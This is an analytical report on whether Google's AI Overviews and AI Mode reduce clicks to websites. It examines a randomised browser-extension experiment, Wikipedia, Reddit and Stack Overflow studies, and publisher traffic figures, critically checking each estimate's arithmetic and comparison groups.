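Google says overviews bring websites fewer but better clicks. Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, has argued that they mainly remove "bounce clicks", visits that the reader abandons almost at once. The June revision tests this by comparing what people did after clicking. If overviews mostly removed bounce clicks, the group without overviews should have had many more of them.

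In both the group with AI overviews and the group without them, about four in ten clicks that opened in the same tab led back to the results page, and about 18% of visits ended within ten seconds with no further activity. Time spent on the site did not differ reliably between the groups. The extra clicks in the group without overviews made up about 40% of its total. If all of them had led to visits that ended within ten seconds, such visits would have made up about 51% of that group's total rather than 18%.

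These measures stop at the page the person opened, so they don't cover purchases or subscriptions. A publisher might value a few committed readers above many who stay for an average length of time. Sen acknowledged in Seufert's podcast episode *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks* that Google might have a larger sample or be measuring something else. Google has not published the data behind its claim, so for now the experiment is the better evidence.

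### Whether users were better off

At the end of the two weeks, about 90% of the participants who had stayed active filled in a survey. They rated their satisfaction with Google, the quality of its information and how easy it was to find things, each from 1 to 5. Average ratings were practically identical in the groups with and without overviews, at about 4 on every question.

Radsch's article is subtitled "AI Overviews Cut Clicks 40% and Give Users Nothing", but the survey can't support the claim that users get nothing. Agarwal pointed out in the interview with Seufert that people may not remember a slight convenience two weeks later. A person who reads an answer on the results page and skips one website may save half a minute, and nobody would expect that to change their general rating of Google. The registered plan listed time spent on the results page as a main outcome, which would help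 to measure the saving, but the April draft does not report it.

The survey could detect differences, though, since it picked up a large drop in the AI Mode group. If overviews had greatly improved search, some sign of it should have appeared in the ratings or in complaints from people who lost them. Agarwal interprets this to mean that people use an overview when it is the first thing on the page and are equally happy with links when it isn't there. On this evidence, the benefit to users is probably small, but its size remains unknown.

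### AI Mode for every search

People in the AI Mode group made 0.36 external clicks per search, 31% fewer than people on normal Google. Agarwal and Sen counted each conversation, including any follow-up questions, as one search, which if anything overstates the clicks per search.

Agarwal and Sen nevertheless treat this part of the study as exploratory because so many participants left it. Some uninstalled the extension, and others installed rival extensions that add a code to each Google search to force a page of plain links. They counted people in the second group as having left at their first search with this code. The participants who remained are no longer a random group. If the people who most wanted links left first, those remaining would click less even without AI Mode, and the figure would exaggerate its effect.

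Dropping out has the opposite effect on the satisfaction ratings. People who stayed rated Google about one point lower than the normal group did on satisfaction and information quality, and 0.87 lower on ease of finding things. Those who had left presumably liked it even less.

The low ratings are weak evidence of how people who choose AI Mode feel about it. The extension sent every search there, including searches by people who only wanted to reach a website they already had in mind, such as their bank's. Having to read a generated reply first is a nuisance, and most of AI Mode's users don't encounter it that way. The group's behaviour does show that even people willing to put up with the conversational page visit fewer websites from it.

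### Beyond desktop Chrome

The experiment excluded phones, where Radsch expects the loss to be greater. One reason to expect this is that an overview fills more of a small screen, and Chapekis and colleagues note that a phone may not display any of the overview's sources until the user asks for more. But people also search for different things on their phones, such as nearby shops, and the extension recorded no phone searches that could test Radsch's expectation.

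Paid volunteers may also differ from the public. The checks on browsing history removed light users, and the participants seem to have clicked more than most people do. In the normal Google group, 40% of searches led to an outside website. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) found that 31.1% of Google queries did so, using desktop browsing records from American households between October 2024 and July 2025. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks*, the market research firm SparkToro estimated that up to 68% of American searches in early 2026 ended without a click to the open web. The definitions differ, but the comparison suggests that the proportional fall in clicks in the experiment is a better guide than the exact number of clicks.

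The effect did not vary reliably with gender or race. It was larger among people over 37, who made about 0.32 fewer clicks per affected search, compared with 0.18 fewer among younger participants. It was also larger among people who had said beforehand that they were comfortable with AI tools. A sample of younger people who distrust AI would probably still have shown a drop in clicks, but a smaller one.

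The experiment also lasted only two weeks, and Google keeps changing the product. Sen thinks that people might learn to scroll past overviews, which would shrink the effect, or that search might come to resemble AI Mode, which would enlarge it. Google has since moved in the second direction. *The AI Overview Just Swallowed the SERP* (2026), an article from the search marketing company On-Page.ai, describes how Google began expanding some overviews automatically on 28 August, after the May redesign. Participants in the experiment had to press a button to read a long overview in full, while the ordinary results stayed closer to the top.

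The article calls the 39.8% loss a minimum for the new design. That is a reasonable guess, since a longer answer pushes the links further down. But Google has also been making the links inside overviews more prominent, and no one has yet published an experiment on the two changes together.

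## Wikipedia, Reddit and Stack Overflow

The randomised experiment measured clicks to websites as a whole. Finding out what happened to one site requires that site's own records, which few publishers release. Sites written by volunteers are an exception. Wikipedia publishes each article's daily views, and researchers can count the posts on Reddit, a forum divided into communities called subreddits, and on Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions.

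Wikipedia is a natural place to look for an effect of AI Overviews. It has more than 130 billion page views a year and, according to industry reports, gets 70–80% of its visits from ordinary search results.

### Comparing an article with its translations

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan could not choose who saw overviews, so they used the fact that Google launched them country by country. American users got overviews in May 2024, while Germany and France had none for the rest of that year. Many English Wikipedia articles have German and French versions, and an event such as a death or a new film often raises traffic to all three.

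Comparing English traffic before and after May would not be enough, because traffic also changes with the seasons and with people's habits. The method called difference-in-differences uses a comparison group to estimate those other changes and subtracts them:

effect = (English after − English before) − (German after − German before)

If search visits to English articles fell by 15% and visits to their German versions fell by 10%, the method would attribute roughly five percentage points of the English fall to overviews. This is right only if visits in both languages would have followed the same trend without the launch. Nobody can observe that, so researchers check whether they followed the same trend before it.

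The revised version of the paper, which was out by September 2026, counts visits that reached an article directly from a search engine each month through 2024. English articles lost 5.45% of these visits relative to German articles and 4.82% relative to French ones. After the launch, the English articles in the study received about 1.85 billion search visits a month. The two estimates average about 5.1%, which implies that the articles would otherwise have received about 1.95 billion, a loss of about 100 million visits a month. This figure excludes any further Wikipedia pages those visitors would have opened.

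Parallel trends before the launch don't rule out the effect of another event at the same time. OpenAI released GPT-4o and made it available to free ChatGPT users in the same week that AI Overviews launched in the United States. If English speakers adopted it faster than German and French speakers did, some of the 5% is due to ChatGPT. Google also disputes the referral measure behind the figure, according to *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026).

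### Why 15% became 5%

The study's May 2026 version gave a much larger estimate, that overviews had cut traffic to English Wikipedia by about 15%, and other researchers still cite that figure. That version counted all page views, including those that did not come from search. It compared English Wikipedia with the Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese and Portuguese editions. The comparison ran from 22 March 2024, when Google began testing overviews on some American searches, to 14 August, the day before it launched them in the main countries where people speak the other four languages.

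The change in data matters less than a change in arithmetic. The averages in the May version, with the four comparison languages pooled, were these:

| Daily views per article | Before | After | Change in views | Change in per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,458 | 1,216 | −242 | −16.6% |
| Four other languages | 153 | 133 | −21 | −13.5% |

English articles kept 83.4% of their views and the other languages kept 86.5%. If English would have lost the same percentage as the others without overviews, its extra loss was about 3.6% (83.4 ÷ 86.5 = 0.964). Subtracting the other languages' loss in views from the English loss gives a larger figure of 221 views a day, or 15% of the English starting level. That calculation rests on a less natural assumption, that an English article would normally have lost the same 21 views as a version with about a tenth of its readers.

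Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan also ran a proportional model in May as a check and got 3.5%. A second check, which gave more weight to busy articles, got 8.1%. They preferred subtraction because publishers earn money from numbers of visits, and because some proportional methods give misleading results when one group is much larger than the other. The revised version bases its main estimates on the proportional model and drops visits from outside search, which overviews could hardly have affected directly.

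The new figure still depends on the comparison language. Search visits to English articles fell by 16.5% relative to Japanese ones through July 2024, the last month before Google launched overviews in Japan. The gap between English and Japanese had been steady in the five months before May, so the usual check of earlier trends gives no reason to discard this result.

One possible explanation is the school calendar. American, German and French students start their holidays between May and July, whereas the Japanese school year starts in April and runs well into July. In a comparison with Japanese, an ordinary summer dip in English traffic would therefore look like an effect of overviews, and a check covering December to April could not reveal the problem. German and French are probably the better comparison, but the estimate is imprecise because it triples when the comparison language changes.

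### How much American searchers changed

About 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States. If only American readers saw overviews, the whole loss must have come from that 40%:

fall among exposed readers = overall fall ÷ share of readers exposed = 5.45% ÷ 0.40 ≈ 14%

The French comparison gives 12%. Both are close to the fall of about 15% in total visits in the randomised experiment.

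The match is less close than it appears. Google brought overviews to Britain and India in August 2024 and to more than 100 countries that October, so many readers outside the United States saw them before the study period ended. If 60% of readers were exposed on average, the fall among those exposed would be about 9%. So 14% is the high end of what the German comparison implies for American searches, and it is a figure for 2024, when overviews were new.

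### Wikimedia's own count

The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia, reported in October 2025 that human page views had fallen by roughly 8% compared with the same months of 2024. In May 2025 its figures had shown a surge of apparently human readers from Brazil, who turned out to be bots designed to look like people, according to Computing's *Wikipedia reports traffic drop, blames AI search and social media*. Readership had seemed steady until staff applied better bot detection to the traffic from March to August 2025 and found that it was shrinking.

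Marshall Miller of the Foundation blamed both generative AI and social media, according to Search Engine Journal's *Wikipedia Traffic Down As AI Answers Rise*. The 8% figure comes from comparing two years without a control group, and it covers every language and every route to the site, so it cannot confirm or contradict the 5% estimate for search visits to English articles.

Some of the decline also predates AI Overviews. DataReportal's *Digital 2025* cites estimates from the marketing firm Semrush that Wikipedia lost 16.5% of its monthly visitors between March 2022 and March 2025. That period began before ChatGPT was released and more than two years before AI Overviews launched in the United States. Outside firms can only estimate a site's traffic, but a second firm's figures showed a similar trend.

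### Reddit communities gained comments

Zhang, Cui and Zhang (2026), in *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem*, used difference-in-differences on Reddit and found a gain. Their comparison group is sexually explicit subreddits, which Google lists among its organic results but does not let its AI overviews cite. Ordinary subreddits can appear in both places.

Zhang and colleagues tracked 70,683 ordinary subreddits and 34,329 adult ones daily from January 2024 to July 2025. They compared the two groups before and after 15 August 2024, when Google first expanded AI Overviews outside the United States. Relative to the adult subreddits, daily comments in ordinary ones rose by 12.0% and the number of people commenting rose by 12.4%. These similar increases suggest that the extra comments came mainly from more people commenting, rather than from regulars writing more.

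Comments on ordinary subreddits rose from 105.4 to 114.5 a day, a gain of 9.1, while those on adult subreddits, the comparison group, fell from 32.3 to 28.8, a loss of 3.5. The 12% estimate combines the two changes into a gain of 12.6 comments a day, so over a quarter of it comes from the decline in adult subreddits. If adult subreddits were shrinking for reasons that didn't affect ordinary ones, the gain is closer to 9%. Zhang and colleagues considered one such reason, American age-verification laws, and concluded that the laws do not apply to Reddit.

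They also tested how far the groups could have drifted apart for other reasons before the result lost statistical significance. For comments, the limit was 30% of the largest divergence before the launch, a small margin for groups as different as advice forums and adult picture-sharing. Anything else that brought newcomers to ordinary subreddits after August 2024, such as a higher place in Google's organic results, would also appear in the estimate as an effect of overviews.

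The study measures comments, not visits, so the number of people who only read Reddit could have fallen while the number of commenters rose. Reddit earns advertising money from both groups. Zhang and colleagues found no clear change in the number of new discussions.

They then asked which communities gained most, using the distinction economists draw between search goods and experience goods. A buyer can judge a search good before using it, but has to use an experience good to know its worth. On the web, a fact is a search good because a summary can deliver all of it, while a discussion of what it is like to live in Paris is an experience good. They used Google's Gemini model to sort the subreddits by whether a reader could get most of the value from the posts without comments or interaction. Communities built on experience gained 17.6 comments a day, and fact-based ones gained 7.7.

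The difference fits the idea that overviews draw attention to discussions they cannot replace. It may be smaller in percentage terms, though, because communities that exist for discussion probably had more comments to begin with. The fact-based communities also gained, so this idea does not explain why Reddit's factual pages did better than Wikipedia's.

The gains shrank after Google launched AI Mode worldwide in August 2025. By the end of that year, the gain in experience-based communities had fallen from about 17 comments a day to fewer than 5, about the same as in fact-based ones. Zhang and colleagues argue that AI Mode, by letting people ask follow-up questions in a conversation, gives them the detail they used to get from Reddit. The timing partly supports this, since their monthly estimates held steady from April to July and fell only after the launch. But Americans could use AI Mode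 from May, so if it keeps people away from Reddit, some decline should have begun then.

### Stack Overflow lost its beginners

Stack Overflow was losing posts before AI Overviews appeared. ChatGPT, released at the end of November 2022, could answer many programming questions immediately. In their 2023 preprint, *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?*, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues compared Stack Overflow with its Russian- and Chinese-language counterparts and two mathematics sites, where they expected ChatGPT to be less useful. Posts on Stack Overflow fell by 15.6% relative to the others, and within six months it was getting about 20,000 fewer posts a week. Their 2024 journal article reported a 25% fall in questions over the same six months.

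Votes on posts hardly changed, so the preprint concluded that their quality had stayed about the same. If ChatGPT had drawn away only the worst questions, the remaining posts should have attracted better votes.

*The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (2026) used an AI system to grade the difficulty of 54,600 questions sampled over five years. The share of basic questions fell from 33.5% before generative AI to about 6.7% three years after its release. If the number of harder questions had stayed the same, this would mean a drop of about 86% in the number of basic ones. The actual drop was probably larger because the site was shrinking.

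Answers fell along with questions. *LLMs and Stack Overflow Discussions* (2024) counted 543,533 answers in a period before ChatGPT and 425,391 in a matching period after it, a drop of 22%. Questions whose asker had accepted an answer fell by 26%. These drops include any decline that was already under way before ChatGPT.

Burtch, Lee and Chen found in 2024 that Stack Overflow lost activity after ChatGPT's release while Reddit had no comparable decline, which they credited to Reddit's stronger social ties. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) studied communities where people ask questions a model can answer directly, and its estimate rules out a fall of more than 3.4%. An earlier study, however, reported an 8.3% fall in Reddit's advice communities.

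### Why one site gains and another loses

The studies count different things (search visits, comments and questions), so their percentages cannot be used to rank the three sites. The studies suggest several reasons why the direction of change differs between them.

The visitor's purpose seems to matter most. A programmer looking for a fix can stop once an answer works, but someone asking whether to leave a job may want to hear from people who did, and to reply to them. Social ties also help keep users. According to a summary of the research in *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026), the site's decline was concentrated among newer users with few connections to the community, while experienced contributors stayed.

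Google's AI Overviews link to their sources, but early versions of ChatGPT answered from their training data and gave no links, so a programmer who got a good answer had no link to follow to Stack Overflow.

Links are worth most to sites that people would not otherwise have found, as with small Spanish newspapers in Google News. Wikipedia is already familiar and often appears near the top of the organic results, where the randomised experiment found the largest losses. A small subreddit that few searchers reached has little search traffic to lose. The Reddit study fits this pattern. Comments grew by 56% in communities with roughly 240 to 2,080 subscribers and by 10% in the largest group.

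How soon AI hurts a site also depends on who its readers are. Stack Overflow and the homework-help company Chegg suffered as early as 2023 because their users, programmers and students, were the first to adopt chatbots, according to UCLA Anderson Review. Most other websites' readers adopted them later and more gradually.

### Readers, editors and donors

Wikipedia carries no advertising, so a lost visit doesn't directly cost it revenue. But its volunteers and donors come from its readers, and the Wikimedia Foundation warned that with fewer visits, "fewer volunteers may grow and enrich the content" and fewer individuals may give money, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors*. Someone who reads Wikipedia's facts in an AI overview sees neither the edit button nor the appeal for donations. Elisabet Carrera, who runs Wikimedia Norway, says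 AI search undermines Wikipedia's model, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *KI-søk kan true Wikipedias modell* (2026).

Audience size also affects how much existing contributors write. A 2011 study cited by Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan found that contributors to Chinese Wikipedia who could still edit wrote less after mainland China blocked the site and cut off much of the community. But the block was a far bigger shock than a 5% fall in search visits, and the visits lost to overviews are probably from people who wanted one fact and were unlikely to edit. Wikipedia could therefore lose a smaller share of its volunteers than of its visits.

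Stack Overflow is more concerning because the people who left were mostly beginners. The remaining questions are harder and better documented, which makes the site more useful to experts today. But if the site no longer attracts beginners, it has fewer people who might become its experts later.

Automated traffic to Wikipedia is growing. Bots and other automated visitors accounted for more than 88 billion page views in 2025, according to Pew Research Center. Computing notes that Wikipedia, which relies on donations and unpaid work, is spending more money and time on detecting them.

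Some researchers are less worried about Wikipedia's future, as the title of King's College London's *Fears of Wikipedia's end overblown but challenges remain warn researchers* suggests. Neal Reeves, first author of the study it describes, still wants a new "social contract" that would let AI companies train on Wikipedia while giving the site more power over its material. The team hopes to turn its work into a tool that Wikipedia's community can use to monitor the effects of AI.

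## News and independent publishers

Commercial publishers release far less traffic data than Wikipedia does, so most available figures come from firms that sell publishers software or marketing advice, or from trade bodies that lobby for them. These figures can still be accurate, but the groups choose which ones to publish, and they measure different things over different periods.

### How far search traffic has fallen

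The widest counts come from Chartbeat, which measures page views across the thousands of news and media sites that use its traffic-analysis software. In *Pageviews are down, but AI's impact is complicated*, Chartbeat reported that page views from Google Search fell 34% between December 2024 and December 2025. Views from Google Discover, a feed of suggested articles in Google's phone apps, fell 16%.

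Chartbeat has also supplied figures for other periods. *Global publisher Google traffic dropped by a third in 2025* (Tobitt, 2026) reports the fall for the year to November 2025. *Publishers test AI search strategies as Google referrals fall 40%* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports the latest fall, which was twice as steep as the previous year's.

| Period | Fall in traffic from Google Search |
|---|---|
| Year to July 2025 | about 20% |
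| Year to November 2025 | 33% |
| Year to December 2025 | 34% |
| Year to July 2026 | 40% |

The fall seems to be speeding up, although the groups of sites differ, from hundreds to more than 2,500. A loss of 20% followed by one of 40% leaves 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% of the original traffic, so these publishers have lost about half of it in two years. Rijo (2026), in *Search drops to 12% of North American publisher pageviews, Chartbeat finds*, reports a similar decline using a different measure. Search supplied 21% of page views in the third quarter of 2025 and 12% a year later, while overall traffic held steady, which implies that search traffic fell by about 43%.

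The starting point inflates some of these percentages. Tobitt also reports that Google search traffic was down only 21% since May 2023. If that figure and the 33% annual fall are both right, search traffic in November 2024 was about 18% higher than in May 2023 (0.79 ÷ 0.67 = 1.18). The American presidential election took place that month, and AI Overviews had already been running in the United States for six months. But the election can't explain the 40% fall to July 2026.

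Search referrals fell most at small sites, according to Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026). Over two years, they fell by 60% at sites with 1,000 to 10,000 page views a day, by 47% at medium-sized sites and by 22% at sites with more than 100,000 daily page views.

Chartbeat describes these changes as a redistribution rather than a collapse, because total weekly page views fell by only 6%, from 7.64 billion in 2024 to 7.19 billion in 2025. It reports that internal traffic (clicks from one page of a site to another) rose from about 38% of page views at news and media sites to 41%, while "dark social" (visits from emails, apps and messages) rose from 7% to 10%.

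Multiplying those shares by the network's totals gives about 2.9 billion internal views a week in both years. Internal traffic's share rose mainly because the total shrank, and a click between two pages of the same site doesn't bring in a new reader. Dark social did grow, by very roughly a third. Chartbeat has an interest in the more hopeful reading because it advises small publishers to build loyalty, which its software helps them measure.

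### Why a fall in click-through rate is not a fall in visits

DMG Media, which owns the *Daily Mail* and *Metro*, told Britain's competition regulator that AI Overviews had cut click-through rates by as much as 89% in 2025 (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search*). The 89% is the largest fall in click-through rates that the company cited, not the overall drop in the *Daily Mail*'s visitors from Google.

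A click-through rate falls if clicks drop, but also if a link appears more often. Seer Interactive, a marketing agency, came across a clear example while tracking the searches on which overviews cited its sample of 53 brands. Seer Interactive's *AIO Impact on Google CTR* (2026) gives these monthly figures:

| 2025 | Appearances | Clicks | Click-through rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | 15.8 million | 398,798 | 2.52% |
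| October | 33.1 million | 400,271 | 1.21% |
| November | 39.5 million | 301,783 | 0.76% |

In October, the brands received slightly more visits than in September, because their appearances rose to 2.10 times the September level while the rate of visits per appearance fell to 0.48 times. In November, visits fell by 25%, less than the 37% fall in the rate.

The words "as much as" also show that the figure is a worst case. The Professional Publishers Association, a British trade body, gave the regulator a similar worst case. A lifestyle publisher's page on how to get rid of a certain insect still appeared on Google's first page about as often as before, but its click-through rate fell from 5.1% to 0.6%, according to Digiday's *Google AI Overviews linked to 25% drop in publisher referral traffic*. Because the page appeared about as often, this 88% fall means it lost most of its search visits.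 If the page had supplied 5% of the site's search visits, the site would have lost 4.4% of them.

In *Bérengère Farcot (Le Temps)* (De Marchi, 2026), Farcot, head of marketing and audience at the Swiss newspaper, says that the click-through rate on a news query had fallen by 40% since Google's AI Overviews arrived in Switzerland in March 2025, but that the paper's total audience was stable.

Another widely repeated figure has the same problem. *New Research*, a press release from Ahrefs, which sells search marketing software, claims in its headline that overviews cost websites 58% of their clicks. Ahrefs compared 150,000 search terms that trigger overviews with 150,000 that don't, using average desktop click-through rates from December 2023 and December 2025. The 58% applies to the top organic result on an affected search, not to whole websites. It is fairly close to the randomised experiment's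 finding that the first result lost about half its clicks under an overview.

Seer Interactive also provides the main evidence that the decline is levelling off. On searches with an overview, the organic click-through rate fell from 3.2% in January 2025 to 1.3% in December, then recovered to 2.4% by February 2026. The recovery covers only two months, and the agency did not adjust for seasonal changes. It also sorted searches by whether they had an overview at the end of the period, so some of its "overview" searches in early 2025 probably had none. Its clients are brands rather than newspapers, and Chartbeat's data to July 2026 show a 40% fall in publishers' visits, with no sign of a similar recovery.

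### Which pages lost readers

Digital Content Next, an American trade body whose members include the *New York Times* and Condé Nast, asked 19 member companies for their Google referrals in May and June 2025. The median was 10% lower than a year earlier, with news brands down 7% and other brands down 14%, according to the group's chief executive (Kint 2025, in *Facts*). Kint describes a 10% fall "over just eight weeks", but the comparison is with the same weeks of 2024. Digiday's headline figure of 25% is the upper end of the range that covers most of the losses.

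The Association of Online Publishers (AOP), a British trade body, commissioned a larger study of eight publishing groups with 147 domains and 10.8 billion page views. In the AOP article *Google search traffic to leading UK publishers set to halve*, Reeves (2026) reports that Google referrals fell 7.1% between the first and second quarters of 2025. News publishers lost about 5%, while consumer and trade titles lost 18%. Guides and how-to articles lost more than 20%, opinion pieces gained 4%, and product reviews barely changed.

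The forecast in Reeves's headline compounds that one quarter's fall nine times, to the third quarter of 2027 (0.929⁹ ≈ 0.52). The fall is a poor basis for a forecast because it compares winter with spring. Referrals to sport rose by 37% and to travel by 22%, which looks seasonal. Referrals to finance fell by 23%, but Britons file their tax returns by the end of January and the tax year closes in early April, so they have less reason to search for financial help in spring. The AOP published the study in July 2026, when the data were already a year old, and it acknowledges that eight premium groups don't represent small publishers.

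Define Media Group, which manages search marketing for large American publishers, analysed clicks for 64 publishers using Search Console, Google's tool for showing site owners their search figures. The publishers' organic search traffic dropped by 16% when overviews launched in 2024, never recovered, and is now down 42%, Tobitt (2026) reports in *US publishers see traffic boost for breaking news from Google Discover*. At Define's 15 leading brands, search visits to how-tos, explainers and reviews fell by 40% from November 2024, while web search visits to breaking news rose by 2%.

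These three groups all want to show harm, but they agree that news has suffered less than advice, which doesn't help their case. DPG Media, which owns 80 online brands in Belgium and the Netherlands, told the analytics firm smartocto the same. It estimated that overviews had reduced the reach of its news sites by at most 1–5%, but said they were already affecting its service-oriented brands. Overviews would produce this pattern because Google shows them mostly for questions, whereas a general loss of interest in news would hurt news more than advice.

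### The study that found a 5% gain

A study published at the end of May 2026 appeared to show that search traffic to publishers had grown. XSquareSEO, a search marketing firm in Ahmedabad, India, compared traffic to 44 large American publishers over two 24-month periods, before and after June 2024. PPC Land reported that estimated visits from organic search rose 5%, from 54.59 billion to 57.32 billion. The *New York Times* gained 39%, the BBC 23% and Axios 80%. Vox lost 54%, *The Atlantic* 52% and the *Washington Post* 35%.

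Visits to the sports site ESPN rose from 4.72 billion to 6.85 billion, which accounts for 78% of the total increase. Visits to the other 43 publishers grew by 1.2%. All 44 are large by Chartbeat's standard, and some of them lost visits, including Bloomberg and the *Wall Street Journal*. The usual summary, that large publishers gained at the expense of smaller ones, is therefore overstated.

Semrush's visit figures are estimates. Such estimates usually combine a site's search rankings and the number of searches with an assumed click rate. If that rate doesn't fully account for AI overviews, the estimate misses at least part of the effect in dispute. Averaging over two years can also hide a late fall in traffic. Axios, which gained the most in the study, told readers two months later in *The digital world disruption* (2026) that Google had "basically stopped" sending people to websites, including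 Axios's. The study and Axios could both be right if Axios gained heavily in 2024 and lost heavily in 2026, but a site's own records are better evidence than an outside estimate.

### The Planet D and other small sites

Debra Corbeil and Dave Bouskill, a Canadian couple, had run the travel blog The Planet D since 2008. In 2024 its traffic fell by 90% and they had to lay people off, according to Xpert.Digital's *Éclater le trafic via Google IA Aperçu*. They noticed that Google's overviews had picked up their Canadian slang. Bouskill said he felt betrayed.

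The slang is good evidence that Google drew on the blog's text, but overviews alone are unlikely to have caused a fall of 90%. If every search that led to The Planet D had gained an overview in 2024, and the blog had lost as large a share of clicks as top-ranked links did in the experiment, it would have kept about half its search visitors. The loss could have been larger, since travel advice is easy to summarise and individual pages can lose far more, as the insect page did. But Google also made a large change to its rankings in March 2024, two months before overviews launched, and a blog that drops from the first page of results to the third can lose nearly all its search visitors without any AI answer.

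The same article also covers Mike Hardaker, whose outdoor site, Mountain Weekly News, had made $250,000 in sales. Businesses this size rarely have an app or many subscribers to fall back on, which is probably one reason the smallest sites Chartbeat tracks lost nearly three times as much search traffic as the largest.

Larger companies have blamed search for cuts too. Business Insider dismissed 21% of its staff in 2025 after what its chief executive, Barbara Peng, called "extreme traffic drops outside of our control". Its organic search traffic had fallen by 55% since April 2022, according to a *Wall Street Journal* extract posted by Claremont McKenna College, but AI Overviews did not exist for the first two years of that period. Vox Media began selling parts of its business in May 2026 and blamed the "decimation of search traffic", according to UCLA Anderson Review.

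### France, where the launch came late

Google extended AI Overviews and AI Mode to searches in French on 22 July 2026, about two years after Britain got overviews. *Quel impact des IA Google sur le trafic des sites d'information ?* (Smyrnaios, 2026) uses this gap to test whether the launch hurt French news sites. It compares Similarweb's traffic estimates for seven French and six British news sites. If the launch had hurt the French sites, they should have fallen further behind the British ones after July.

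In September the median French site had 22.1% fewer visits than a year before, and the median British site had 26.6% fewer. Visits from organic search were down 26.4% in France and 31.6% in Britain. The French decline began in April, just after a Google ranking update in which 239 French domains lost search visibility and 17 gained it.

Smyrnaios also examined 161 searches that bring readers to three big French sites. The share of clicks that came from searches with an overview rose from 0.3% in July to 19% in September. None of the twelve searches that triggered an overview was about current news. They included "programme tv" (TV listings), "meteo paris" (Paris weather) and "pain perdu" (French toast). These searches still matter to newspapers. *Le Figaro* received 361,000 clicks in September from "programme tv" alone, compared with 260,000 from its ten biggest news and information searches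 together, and service pages like its television listings help to pay for its journalism.

Thirteen sites is a small sample, and the gap between the two countries changed by more than ten points from month to month. Britain is also an imperfect comparison because Google was expanding its AI features there in the same months, so an effect shared by both countries would not show up as a difference between them.

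Ahrefs did find an early effect when it compared traffic to 963 websites of all kinds in the 28 days before the French launch and the nine days after it (Fernandez, 2026, *AI Overviews*). The median click-through rate fell by 5.7%, and by 23.1% at sites where more than a fifth of searches triggered an overview. Median clicks fell by 8.8%, more than the click-through rate, so people probably also saw these sites less often in search results, as expected during the French summer holidays.

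*Le Monde* said in September that its audience had not dropped since the launch of AI Overviews (Southern, 2026, *Le Monde Says AI Overviews Haven't Hurt Its Audience So Far*). The paper's app traffic and subscriber numbers complicate the before-and-after comparison. Readers who open the app don't pass through Google, so a stable audience could hide a fall in search visits. In November, its chief executive, Louis Dreyfus, called AI an "easy scapegoat" for publishers with low readership (The Irish Times, 2026, *‘Easy scapegoat’ for news publishers to blame AI for low readership*).

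### Other causes of the decline

Dreyfus has a point, because several other things reduced publishers' traffic in the same years. Google's ranking updates were the most important for search traffic. An update moves clicks from some sites to others, so it can easily explain one site's collapse, but it can explain a loss across thousands of publishers only if the clicks are going to other kinds of site, such as forums and video.

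Social media companies also send fewer readers. PPC Land reported that Facebook referrals to publishers fell by 50% in a year. This drop lowers total visits but can't explain a fall in search visits.

The third cause is lower demand for news. More than a billion people lived in countries that voted in 2024, so interest in news was bound to be lower in 2025. Some of the decline may be longer-term. Clarkson-Bennett (2026), in *Habitual Publisher Traffic Is Collapsing*, argues that direct visits and searches for publishers by name had been falling for some time, and that AI is not the root cause. Define's data offer some support, since home-page traffic at its 15 leading brands fell by 19%. People who search for a newspaper by name want to read that newspaper, and the randomised experiment found no reliable effect of overviews on such searches.

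The experiment allows a rough division of the 34% fall in 2025. It found that overviews removed between 15% and 19% of users' clicks per search. If publishers suffered the same loss as other sites, and all of it fell within that year, then

remaining fall = 1 − 0.66 ÷ 0.81 ≈ 19%

using the larger estimate, or 22% using the smaller. Overviews would account for roughly half the decline at most. They were already common in December 2024, so part of their effect came before the year began, and news sites meet fewer of them than average. On the other hand, the experiment left out phones, and it did not count people who had moved to AI Mode or to chatbots. For a site built on how-to articles, overviews could well be the main cause. For a newspaper that lives on current events, they probably aren't.

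### Google's account of clicks

Google rejects the publishers' account. Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, wrote in August 2025 that total clicks to websites were "relatively stable" and that outside studies wrongly suggested dramatic declines in aggregate traffic. Google's Nick Fox told the BBC that "the web is thriving". A month after Reid's post, critics pointed to a Google court filing that described the open web as in "rapid decline". *Google got caught saying the open web is in ‘rapid decline’* (Lichtenberg, 2025) contrasts the filing with the company's positive public statements. Google said the phrase referred to display advertising on the open web.

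Reid's claim and Chartbeat's figures can both be true, because total clicks can stay stable while publishers lose many of theirs. If publishers receive 10% of the clicks that Google sends out and lose 34% of them, the total falls by only 3.4%, and a gain of just under 4% across all other sites would offset that. Reid also says that the remaining clicks are of higher quality, but the randomised experiment found no sign that the lost visits were worse than the ones that remained.

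Google could settle much of this from its own logs, but it has not published the yearly totals behind its claim of "relatively stable" clicks, or click-through rates with and without an overview. Kint wants it to release auditable click-through rates by type of search, subject and country. When overviews arrived in France, the trade body GESTE (2026) complained that Search Console still gave publishers no separate data on clicks from AI features.

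Google has since given site owners a report on their appearances in AI features. Ziff Davis, a large American digital publisher, pointed to this report in November when it announced that organic Google referrals had fallen by about 37%, according to Southern (2026), in *Ziff Davis Says Organic Google Referrals Fell About 37%*. A year earlier the company was reporting small traffic increases and playing down the problem, according to Digiday's *Publishers swap traffic angst for strategy in Q3 earnings*. A count of appearances helps a publisher see where overviews cite it, but not how many people would have clicked without the overview.

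### Finding readers without Google

Publishers have mostly responded by trying to reach readers directly. The technology site The Verge is putting more effort into subscriptions, podcasts and newsletters, and is making its website work more like a social network, according to Michigan Public's *Online news publishers face 'extinction-level event' from Google's AI-powered search* (2025). HuffPost gets 75% of its traffic from its home page and the clicks that start there, up from 70% a year earlier, PPC Land reported. The fall in search traffic hurt advertising revenue at the magazine publisher People Inc., which is looking to other platforms and to licensing its work to AI companies.

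Subscriptions suit some publishers much better than others. Readers may pay for one or two newspapers, but few will subscribe to a site they visit once to find out how to remove a stain. Digital Content Next's members still earn 78% of their digital revenue from advertising.

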